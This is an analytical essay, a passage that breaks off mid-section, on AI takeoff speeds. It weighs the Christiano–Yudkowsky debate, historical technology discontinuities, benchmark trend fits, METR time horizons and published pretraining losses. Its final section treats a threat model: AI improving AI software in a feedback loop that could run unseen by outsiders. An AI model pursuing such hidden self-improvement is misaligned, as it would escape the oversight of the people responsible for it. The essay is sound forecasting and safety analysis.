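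### Does smooth progress count as evidence?

Without forecasts made in advance, people have to decide afterwards how strongly each result supports either side. Yudkowsky was already doing this in the autumn of 2021. In Christiano and Yudkowsky, he called one October result an iota of evidence for Christiano. Two weeks later he wrote that EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games, would falsify Christiano's view as applied to current AI if the reports about it were true.

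Forecasters now disagree in the same way about the years since. Some think the gradual view has done better. It predicted heavy investment and steadily more useful products, while the sudden view predicted almost nothing about this period, and Yudkowsky had doubted that early AI would have much economic effect. One forecaster puts the likelihood ratio at about 2 to 1 in favor of the gradual view, which would move someone from 90% confidence in the sudden view to 82%. A 2 to 1 ratio is one bit of evidence, so anyone who gave the Olympiad bet its full weight and treated the two as independent would return to their original confidence.

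Others reply that the argument was always about what happens once AI can do AI research with little or no human involvement. They say nobody made strong predictions about the years before that, so smooth progress in those years doesn't prove anyone wrong. One of them finds the smoothness mildly surprising, but would still bet at 2 to 1 that the central predictions of *Takeoff speeds* will turn out false.

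The 2021 conversations only partly support this reply. When Christiano described trillions of dollars flowing into AI before the end, Yudkowsky said it sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. His $50 billion marker also concerned the years before the transition. Heavy investment is therefore some evidence for Christiano by Yudkowsky's standard, though Yudkowsky called the lower marker weak and said that a gigantic AI project would not shock him. Steady gains on benchmarks are weaker evidence, since both men would have extrapolated those trends.

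Their deeper disagreement was about how self-improvement begins. In the conversation with Cotra, Christiano proposed asking how long a given AI would take to improve itself explosively without human help. He expected this time to shrink smoothly, perhaps halving each year. Cotra suggested that for weak enough systems both men would answer "never". Yudkowsky expected the answer to drop from never to a fairly short time, while Christiano expected it to drop to a long time and keep falling. If the drop Yudkowsky expected does happen, progress before it could still be perfectly smooth.

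Gradualists point out that AI already does part of the work of AI research, and some cannot imagine that going from 99.99% automation to 100% would change everything. Their opponents have answered that AI-driven research accounts for little of the progress so far. That answer gets weaker as AI does more of the work, and researchers can measure how much it does. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts self-improvement but still rejects a sudden takeoff.

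People also disagree about whether takeoff has started. World output has not doubled in four years, so on one reading, takeoff in Christiano's sense has not begun, and nobody has had much chance to see how fast it will be. Others think it has begun unevenly, with programs that fall short of general intelligence but already make programmers and mathematicians more productive.

If the transition has begun, the economy's ordinary growth is some evidence against the gradual view. For world output to double in the four years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, it would have to grow by an average of 19% a year. A forecaster who expects extremely powerful AI by 2030 and sees no sign of such growth should lean towards a sudden transition, even if benchmark scores have risen smoothly.

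## How often have past technologies jumped?

Because so few bets exist to settle the argument, both sides also appeal to the history of other technologies. If most inventions have improved in small steps, that is some reason to expect the same of AI. The largest attempt to check this is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), led by the researcher Katja Grace and last substantially updated in 2020.

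AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly, many from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora. It set aside many for lack of data and completed 21 case studies. For each, it chose one or more things to measure, such as the height of the tallest structure or the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing, for a total of 38 trends.

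### Measuring a jump in years

The study measures a jump as the years of progress it represents at the old rate, which is AI Impacts' usual measure, minus the time the advance took. An advance worth 100 years of progress that took five years counts as a jump of 95. To project the old trend, the researchers usually assumed either a straight line or steady percentage growth. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged the new point to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

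They found 88 jumps of ten years or more. Most occurred in trends so noisy, short or irregular that a departure meant little. Only 20 were robust, and 14 of those were also large. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump. These jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend, but occurred only about once per thousand years of trend.

Ten events caused all 14.

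| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
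| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per kilogram of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

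Several famous inventions are not among the large jumps. Penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the current boom in AI, was less than ten years ahead of the previous trend, though that trend covered only two years.

### What the clearest jumps had in common

Four of the ten events involve crossing the Atlantic, and the flight of 1919 shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record for an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But early aeroplanes could fly only a few hundred feet, and by the time one had the range to cross without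 stopping, aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the fastest liner. AI could make a similar jump if it has to reach some minimum level of reliability before it can do research unaided.

A jump of this kind can be predictable. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Grace points out that someone who saw rockets improving faster than aeroplanes could have predicted a leap in speed when rockets reached that range.

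Nuclear weapons and the superconductor both depended on newly discovered physics. The Paris Gun and the *Great Eastern* were extreme on one measure but served their purposes poorly. The gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away, but it could reliably hit only a target the size of a city. The ship weighed about five times as much as any before it, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years.

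These two cases fit a wider pattern. Sixteen of the trends measured a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, and contained 73 of the 88 jumps. Six measured something closer to what the product was for, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, and contained two jumps, neither of them large. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggests this is because people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and usually find many small ones. That supports the gradual view, since AI companies care a great deal about how useful their products are, though six trends are a small sample.

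Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the pace of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress.

### Nuclear explosives by weight and by price

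The atomic bomb is the clearest jump in the study and the clearest example of how much the result depends on the measure. Over roughly a thousand years, the best explosives went from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice, which is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That took a little over eleven more doublings, which at the old rate would have taken more than 5,500 years. With more exact data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 if the earlier trend was linear rather than exponential.

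The same bomb was no bargain. These are the costs of explosive power equal to one ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One additional atomic bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| Average of the first nine bombs, including development | $111,000 |

The figures are rough. The prices of the older explosives don't include the rest of the bomb, and AI Impacts found too few early prices to draw a trend. But the figures don't suggest that nuclear weapons were suddenly cheap.

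Delivery also changes the comparison, because one aeroplane could drop an atomic bomb, while delivering the same power in ordinary bombs took a fleet. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano estimates that by 1950, when the United States had more than a hundred atomic bombs, killing with them cost about a tenth as much as firebombing, with development costs included. By his figures, the bomb took about four years to build and about four more to clearly overtake conventional weapons. A commenter replied that armies do not plan by cost per ton of TNT, and proposed measuring the time it takes to destroy a target. By that measure the change was immediate, since a single mission could do as much damage as a whole campaign had before. Others doubted that the slow bombers of the 1940s would have got through Soviet defences.

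A forecaster in 1940 would therefore have needed to know which of these measures would matter. The 7,000-year figure also doesn't directly support Yudkowsky's comparison between AI and a nuclear reactor. AI Impacts attributes the jump to the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy, but Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that Yudkowsky's analogy concerns the chain reaction.

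### A less selective sample

AI Impacts looked for jumps where people already suspected them, so its 32% is at best a loose upper limit for similar technologies. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies, ranging from aviation to roller coasters, from a Wikipedia list and judged each one mainly from its Wikipedia article. He thought 19 had jumped at some point, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He rated the jumps in 12 technologies, or 24% of the sample, as big.

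Not all of those would pass the stricter test. AI Impacts had studied seven of the technologies that Sempere rated as big jumps, and had confirmed three. At that rate, about five of his twelve would pass, or 10% of the sample. Sempere himself guessed four. He also estimated that a technology that does jump has about a 1% chance of doing so in any given year. For AI, he raised the overall figure to 30% and the yearly chance to 2%, based on his experience as a forecaster rather than a formal method.

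His sample is fairer, but he judges the cases in it more loosely. One of his twelve was the MOSFET, the type of transistor inside modern chips. Commenters objected that it was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and that the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959.

Both studies may also be too coarse for a field that moves as fast as AI. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined that the United States had secretly spent $1 trillion on a single AI project when the largest projects cost about $100 million, a ten-thousandfold increase. Computing for AI was then growing so quickly that the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts counts only jumps of at least ten years, so it would leave out a jump that could put one country far ahead of the rest.

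### Which past cases resemble AI?

To estimate a base rate, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to treat as similar to AI. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano prefers the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, chess engines, computers, ships and world output. Yudkowsky prefers nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, Bitcoin, AlphaGo, the protein-folding program AlphaFold and the evolution of humans from ape-like ancestors. The essay calls trading such analogies "reference class tennis", since each side can always respond with another example.

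Some of these examples are weaker than they look. Chess supports Christiano well, because the rating of the best program was never ten years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018, and a four-year lead in 2008 stands out on the graph. Ships are a poor example for him because of the *Great Eastern*, which was 400 years ahead of trend if ships had been growing at a steady percentage rate, though only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was itself accelerating. Yudkowsky's example, the first aeroplane, was a jump in the sense that earlier machines could barely fly. But the study found only one jump of more than ten years in flight speed between 1903 and 1976, in 1956.

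AlphaGo is a borderline case. In 2021 Christiano calculated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. AlphaGo's successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which amounted to 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the earlier trend. He subtracted at least two years for the extra computing it used while playing, and more because programs that train against themselves tend to get inflated ratings. All things considered, his best guess was still about ten years, the smallest jump that AI Impacts counts. Yudkowsky again suspected hindsight, but Christiano answered that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

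The Industrial Revolution looks like part of a smooth curve on a long-run graph of British output. But a critic of Sempere's post argued that such curves can be drawn for almost anything, including the spread of the coronavirus, and that it is more useful to ask whether other people had time to react. European shipbuilding, for example, may have advanced steadily, but the results did not look gradual to the Aztecs.

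### Starting from a base rate

Yudkowsky has said he expects general AI to be a disaster largely because he expects it to be different from earlier technologies. If he is right about that difference, no list of past inventions can refute him. In *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, Christiano, Yudkowsky and seven others discuss whether such lists should count as evidence at all.

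Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger argued that the record of past technologies should count for very little. He imagined an alien telling people in 1800 that new physics would one day allow a bomb able to destroy a city. To judge whether the first such bomb might destroy the whole Earth, they should study the physics, because they could learn almost nothing from the history of ships and buildings. Bensinger also argued that general intelligence has already taken over the world once, in humans. He compared relying on the record of all technologies to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops do not sell books.

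Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that a base rate is a starting point that details can change a great deal. If all you know about Alice is that she lives in the United States, she probably doesn't keep a fake skeleton at home, but learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween makes it much more likely. For the bomb, "entirely new physics" was such a detail. Shah saw nothing comparable in AI, because he did not think human intelligence was a different kind of thing from what neural networks do. He accepted 24% as a reasonable chance that a field will jump at some point in its history. For a jump just as AI reaches human level, he started from about 5%, because that claim is narrower and people have worked on AI for decades and probably found many of the easy improvements.

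A forecaster who starts with a 5% probability of a jump needs evidence 19 times as probable under a jump as without one (4.2 bits) to reach even odds, while one who starts at 24% needs a ratio of only about 3.2 (1.7 bits). The difference of about two and a half bits is more than twice what Yudkowsky gained from the Olympiad bet. So base rates matter, and they make it unreasonable to be nearly certain of a jump without a specific argument about AI, but they cannot show whether that argument is correct. The history of bridges and superconductors provides very little evidence about whether general intelligence is a new kind of thing or more of the same, which is the point that divides Shah and Bensinger.

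### Building a forecast from the parts

One forecaster accepts that the reference class is empty, since nobody has ever seen a general AI, but thinks people can still estimate a takeoff from what they do know. AI is much easier to improve than a human brain, because its developers can copy it, rewrite it and give it more computing power. The long history of world output suggests how strongly growth leads to further growth. The forecaster also compared AI's revenue growth with investment in AI, using rough 2021 figures of $50 billion in revenue and $100 billion in investment, and estimated that AI improves about a hundred times as fast for a given effort as human civilisation has.

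Combined, these estimates gave a median of three months from the first general AI to runaway growth, with a one-in-four chance of it taking more than a year. When the forecaster let AI take over human work gradually in the model, the chance of large economic effects years beforehand was 95%, but the chance that world output would double in four years before it doubled in one was only 50%.

A commenter objected that the estimates greatly overstated what it cost to build leading models, which would change the speed. A more serious problem is that the forecaster had too little data to estimate how long AI would take to go from helping researchers to replacing them. The forecaster had to assume a schedule, and the same model produced either a gradual or a sudden takeoff depending on which schedule was used.

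## Can a trend line show a break before it comes?

Without a schedule for the years ahead, a forecaster can still check whether the curve of AI progress so far has begun to bend. An invented example shows how late a bend can become visible. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and is growing by 2% a year. One forecaster expects that rate to continue, so that the quantity follows the exponential e^(0.02t), where t is the number of years. Another expects the growth rate to rise with the level reached, so that the quantity follows the hyperbola 50/(50 − t) and goes to infinity in 50 years. The hyperbola also starts out growing at 2% a year.

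| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola | Hyperbola higher by | Hyperbola's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.105 | 1.111 | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 1.221 | 1.250 | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 25 | 1.649 | 2.000 | 21% | 4% |
| 40 | 2.226 | 5.000 | 125% | 10% |
| 45 | 2.460 | 10.000 | 307% | 20% |

If measurements are typically off by 5%, a 2% gap is hard to distinguish from error. If the hyperbola is the true curve, ten yearly measurements would together favour it by only about 0.4 bits on average. The evidence would reach 20 to 1 in its favour in about year 16.

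That assumes the first forecaster fixes the starting level at 1 and growth at 2%. A real forecaster has to estimate both from the same data, and will choose values that fit. With a suitable starting level, an exponential growing at 2.2% a year stays within about 0.3% of the hyperbola for the first ten years, and one growing at 2.8% stays within about 3% for the first 25. When both the level and the rate are estimated, the evidence reaches 20 to 1 only in about year 28. If measurements are typically off by 20%, it takes until about year 39, eleven years before the hyperbola becomes infinite.

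A hyperbola bends from the beginning, so better measurements would reveal it sooner. But if a line runs straight until year 30 and then turns sharply upward, its first 30 years are identical to those of a line that never turns, and no amount of precision will tell them apart. The threshold that Yudkowsky expects in self-improvement could produce this kind of sharp break.

### Eight curves and four measures of AI

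Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses four measures of ability to test whether AI progress has already departed from its earlier trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The time horizon, from the evaluation group METR, is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The other two are indexes, one built from several mathematics tests and the other from WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

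The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, listed here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest.

| Curve | What happens to the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Stays the same |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Changes once, possibly with a jump |
| A line with at most one bend | Stays the same or changes once |
| A line plus a logarithmic term | Rises, but more and more slowly |
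| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so the researchers scored the curves on how well they predicted later results. For ECI, they fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and measured its error on models released over the following six months. Then they added one more result to the fit, predicted again, and so on through the data. They also repeated the comparison with small parts of the data removed. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these repeats counted as one of the best.

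Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On those three, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and another to all other models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But on any single measure, several of the other accelerating curves did about as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Six months is a short time in which to tell these curves apart. A single change of pace and a pace that keeps rising can imply very different dates for transformative AI, yet predict similar results for the next few models.

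The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Its tasks allow few attempts and no tools, and developers had not aimed their recent training at such tasks, which may explain why it differed from the other measures. The index also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change of pace could have gone undetected. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, which lets developers train models by trial and error. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

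The winning fit also uses separate lines for reasoning models and other models, which a forecaster could not have drawn at the start of 2024 because reasoning models did not yet exist. The study therefore confirms a break more than a year after it happened.

### What the scale does to the shape

Whether a curve bends depends partly on the units of its vertical axis. In the model behind the mathematics index, a system of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where a measures how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. When a = 1, a system whose ability equals the difficulty gets the question right 50% of the time. One more unit of ability raises that to 73%, and another raises it to 88%. The two steps are equal on the ability scale, but they need not take equal effort or have equal effects on the world. Stretching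 the top of the scale would turn a straight trend line into an accelerating one.

Developers train models on the kinds of tasks that appear in benchmarks, so a change in training can make several indices turn upward together. Those upturns would not be independent evidence that AI progress in general has sped up.

An industry-wide trend line can hide what individual companies are doing. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 break in ECI came from OpenAI, which overtook its rivals and so set the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no break that year. Their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up. On this account, each company sped up about twofold only once, so the two breaks don't mean that the industry's pace doubled twice. The second break could be the same advance in training reaching Anthropic later.

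Forecasters can also describe Anthropic's break in different ways. METR published a chart of scores on Anthropic's internal version of ECI and argued that a single jump could not account for them. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew the chart and found that the points fit quite well with a jump at the release of the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A steeper slope, if it lasts, matters much more for forecasts than a one-off gain from building a bigger model, but there are too few points to tell how much of the change came from each.

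### How long the tasks are getting

METR estimates a model's time horizon by giving it tasks, mostly in programming and research, that people have also done. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the model succeeds half the time. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks (METR, 2026). The estimated doubling time of horizons over the whole record hardly changed, at 196.5 days, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. By October it was about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. At that rate, horizons grow about sevenfold a year, with a range of fivefold to elevenfold across the interval.

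In METR's data, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take another 7.4 doublings, or about 2.6 years at 129 days each. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in about 1.9 years and become infinite in about 3.5. After the first three doublings, which take about a year, the accelerating curve would be only five weeks ahead of the steady one, which is much less than the uncertainty about the doubling time.

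The slope of this trend is more reliable than its level. METR had treated the average time of successful human attempts as the exact length of each task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with uncertainty about those times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Even a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress. The slope could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary worker.

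The measurements are weakest for the newest models, where a forecaster looking for a break most needs them. These models succeed at nearly all the tasks in the set, so their estimated horizons depend mostly on a few long tasks. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by as much as 20% and changed those of earlier models less. It had first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate. METR also measures only some models, and by October several of the newest had no published horizon.

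METR updated its measurements in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models on work that matters for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend in programming tasks is therefore consistent with two outcomes. It may continue for some time before AI can choose a research direction, or AI may gain that ability abruptly if its judgment improves late.

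### OpenAI's losses

The clearest break so far is in pretraining loss, which companies had kept private. Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the resulting base model predicts text, so lower is better. It doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on.

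In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left a newer, unreleased model out of the fit. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR gives a range of about four to ten.

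On the steeper line, loss fell by about 0.12 between February and November, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the old pace. By AI Impacts' method, that is a lead of about four and a half years, less than half the lead AI Impacts required in its study to count a jump.

Nothing in the earlier losses pointed to the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. A forecaster with this chart at the end of 2025 would have seen an almost flat line and had more reason to predict a slowdown in pretraining than a sevenfold acceleration. Outsiders did not have the chart, and learned of the February break only in late November, when OpenAI chose to publish.

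### Two years of research at once

The acceleration may have come from applying a backlog of research all at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger base models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Meanwhile, OpenAI had acquired more computing power than its base models were using. Once it fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply the delayed research and scale up several times in quick succession. About five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, which is enough time because outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. gw is not certain that this is what happened, but considers it the default explanation.

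The loss of GPT-4.5 gives the idea some support. The model was larger than others released around the same time and had a loss of about 0.876, compared with 0.902 for o3, which came out later. OpenAI could evidently reach a lower loss by building a bigger model, so the flat stretch did not mark a limit of the technology.

A two-year backlog does not quite explain the whole drop by itself, however. If loss had been falling at an underlying 0.022 a year, two years of delayed progress would account for only 0.044 of it. Explaining all of it would require an underlying pace of about 0.06 a year, averaged over the two slow years and the nine fast months. That is nearly three times the pace OpenAI recorded before the break. The higher figure may be right, since the recorded pace includes the failures, but the evidence for it has to come from outside the flat part of the curve.

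Part of the change in slope could also come from the measurement. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and GPT-4o divides text differently from GPT-4. Mowshowitz suggests the chart may not correct for this. Larger tokens are each harder to predict, so an uncorrected switch could have hidden real progress before 2026 and made the early line too flat. The switch could not have caused the fall from GPT-5.2 onwards. The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the shape of the graph was an artifact of measurement. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the result.

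Forecasters could separate these explanations with more data. If OpenAI published the computing power used for each model, they could see how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Losses on other kinds of text would show whether the result is peculiar to OpenAI's code. The next few models will also help, because a backlog of delayed research runs out. If loss is still falling by 0.156 a year in 2028, delayed research from 2024 will no longer be a good explanation, but a return to a slower pace would fit that explanation well. The slope alone cannot show whether AI's own contribution to research caused the acceleration.

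### Anthropic's losses

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic became the second company to publish its record. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the losses of Anthropic's models since the first Claude model. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was answering Pachocki's proposal that companies agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models better. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the values.

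| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

As Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Anthropic's far lower numbers therefore don't show that its models are better than OpenAI's.

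Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from there to the November model. This crude comparison of end points mixes released and unreleased models, but it shows the pace doubling, while OpenAI's data show a sevenfold increase. METR also thinks Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

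If a change across the whole field had made pretraining seven times as fast, Anthropic should have sped up by more than a factor of two. The comparison favours gw's explanation for much of OpenAI's break, but that explanation does not account for any speedup at Anthropic, which had no comparable stall. Anthropic's twofold increase is based on only a few models and could be luck or the effect of building larger models, so a forecaster should want another year of data before projecting it forward.

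Companies can see such changes in their own models well before the public does. In August 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.238, close to the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, its strongest released model when Kaplan wrote. Loss is available as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning begins, and Kaplan calls it an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Publishing losses regularly would let everyone else see the changes sooner, but it would give notice only of the next model, which is months of warning at best.

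### Different measures break at different times

A forecaster who watched only loss would have missed the acceleration of 2024. OpenAI's models improved greatly on Anthropic's version of ECI while their loss hardly changed.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

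The first three Sonnet models in Anthropic's table show the same thing, with scores of 130, 132.9 and 140.5 at identical loss. Reinforcement learning had made the models more capable without making their base models better at predicting text. Kaplan concludes that loss sets a minimum on what a model can do, but not a maximum.

The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but neither ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a matching break. Three METR researchers suggested a reason on December 5, in a note that Techkoll reports. Models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, and progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores even when loss changes little. Both indices let models write as much as is useful, so they reflect both kinds of progress. If the researchers are right, better reasoning drove most of the gains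 in 2024 and 2025, and better base models accounted for a larger share in 2026, leaving the overall pace roughly steady. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

The result is awkward for both sides of the older argument. Yudkowsky had expected a chart of techniques to look smooth while a chart of results jumped. In 2026 the measure closer to technique broke from its trend, while the measures of results stayed on theirs. That suits Christiano, who expects many small improvements to add up to steady progress. But a total made up of irregular parts stays smooth only if one part happens to rise when another stalls. If reasoning and pretraining had both surged in the same year, ECI would have jumped with no sign of it in the earlier values.

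### A date from a warning signal

Climate scientists have tried to estimate the date of a collapse before it begins, which is harder than detecting a bend. Their main example is the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. Theory suggests that as a system nears a tipping point, the forces that restore it weaken. It then recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer. Researchers can measure both changes while the average still looks normal, and extrapolate them to the point where the restoring force would vanish.

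In 2023 Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen applied this method to sea-surface temperatures recorded in the northern Atlantic since 1870. Their best estimate for the collapse of the Atlantic circulation was 2057, with a 95% interval from 2025 to 2095. To calculate that interval, they assumed that the circulation follows a particular kind of equation near its tipping point, that the pressure on it grows steadily, and that temperatures in one region of the ocean represent the whole system.

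Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues examined those assumptions in 2024. They tried other temperature records and other ways of representing the circulation, and considered how scientists had filled gaps in the early measurements, when few ships took readings. The estimated dates then ranged from 2050 to 8065. They concluded that even if the circulation is approaching a tipping point, extrapolating from the historical record cannot reliably date it. Fluctuations that grow larger and last longer can still be a reason to worry that a system has become less stable.

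AI forecasters have less to work with than the Ditlevsens, who had 150 years of temperatures and a physical theory of how a system behaves near a tipping point. METR's fit to OpenAI's loss curve uses 13 points covering about four years, and there is no accepted theory of how AI progress should look shortly before a threshold. Ben-Yami and colleagues could also assume for the sake of argument that a tipping point exists, but Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI has one.

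## Would AI speeding up AI research settle the question?

Most people who expect a sudden transition now think the tipping point will come from a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and the improved AI then improves it further. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, writing that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

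The loop matters to the sudden view because it could run with few outward signs. A company could improve its software many times over in data centres it already owned while the economy grew at its usual 3%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that raise economic output. The loop requires only the narrow abilities to improve. If they improved much faster than the broad ones, AI software could accelerate without a matching acceleration in the economy, and the transition would probably count as sudden under Christiano's output test.

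### When each doubling comes sooner

Economists often describe technological progress with a growth law of this form:

dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing it needs to reach a given level of ability. A doubles if a new method halves the computing needed. E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra effort, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

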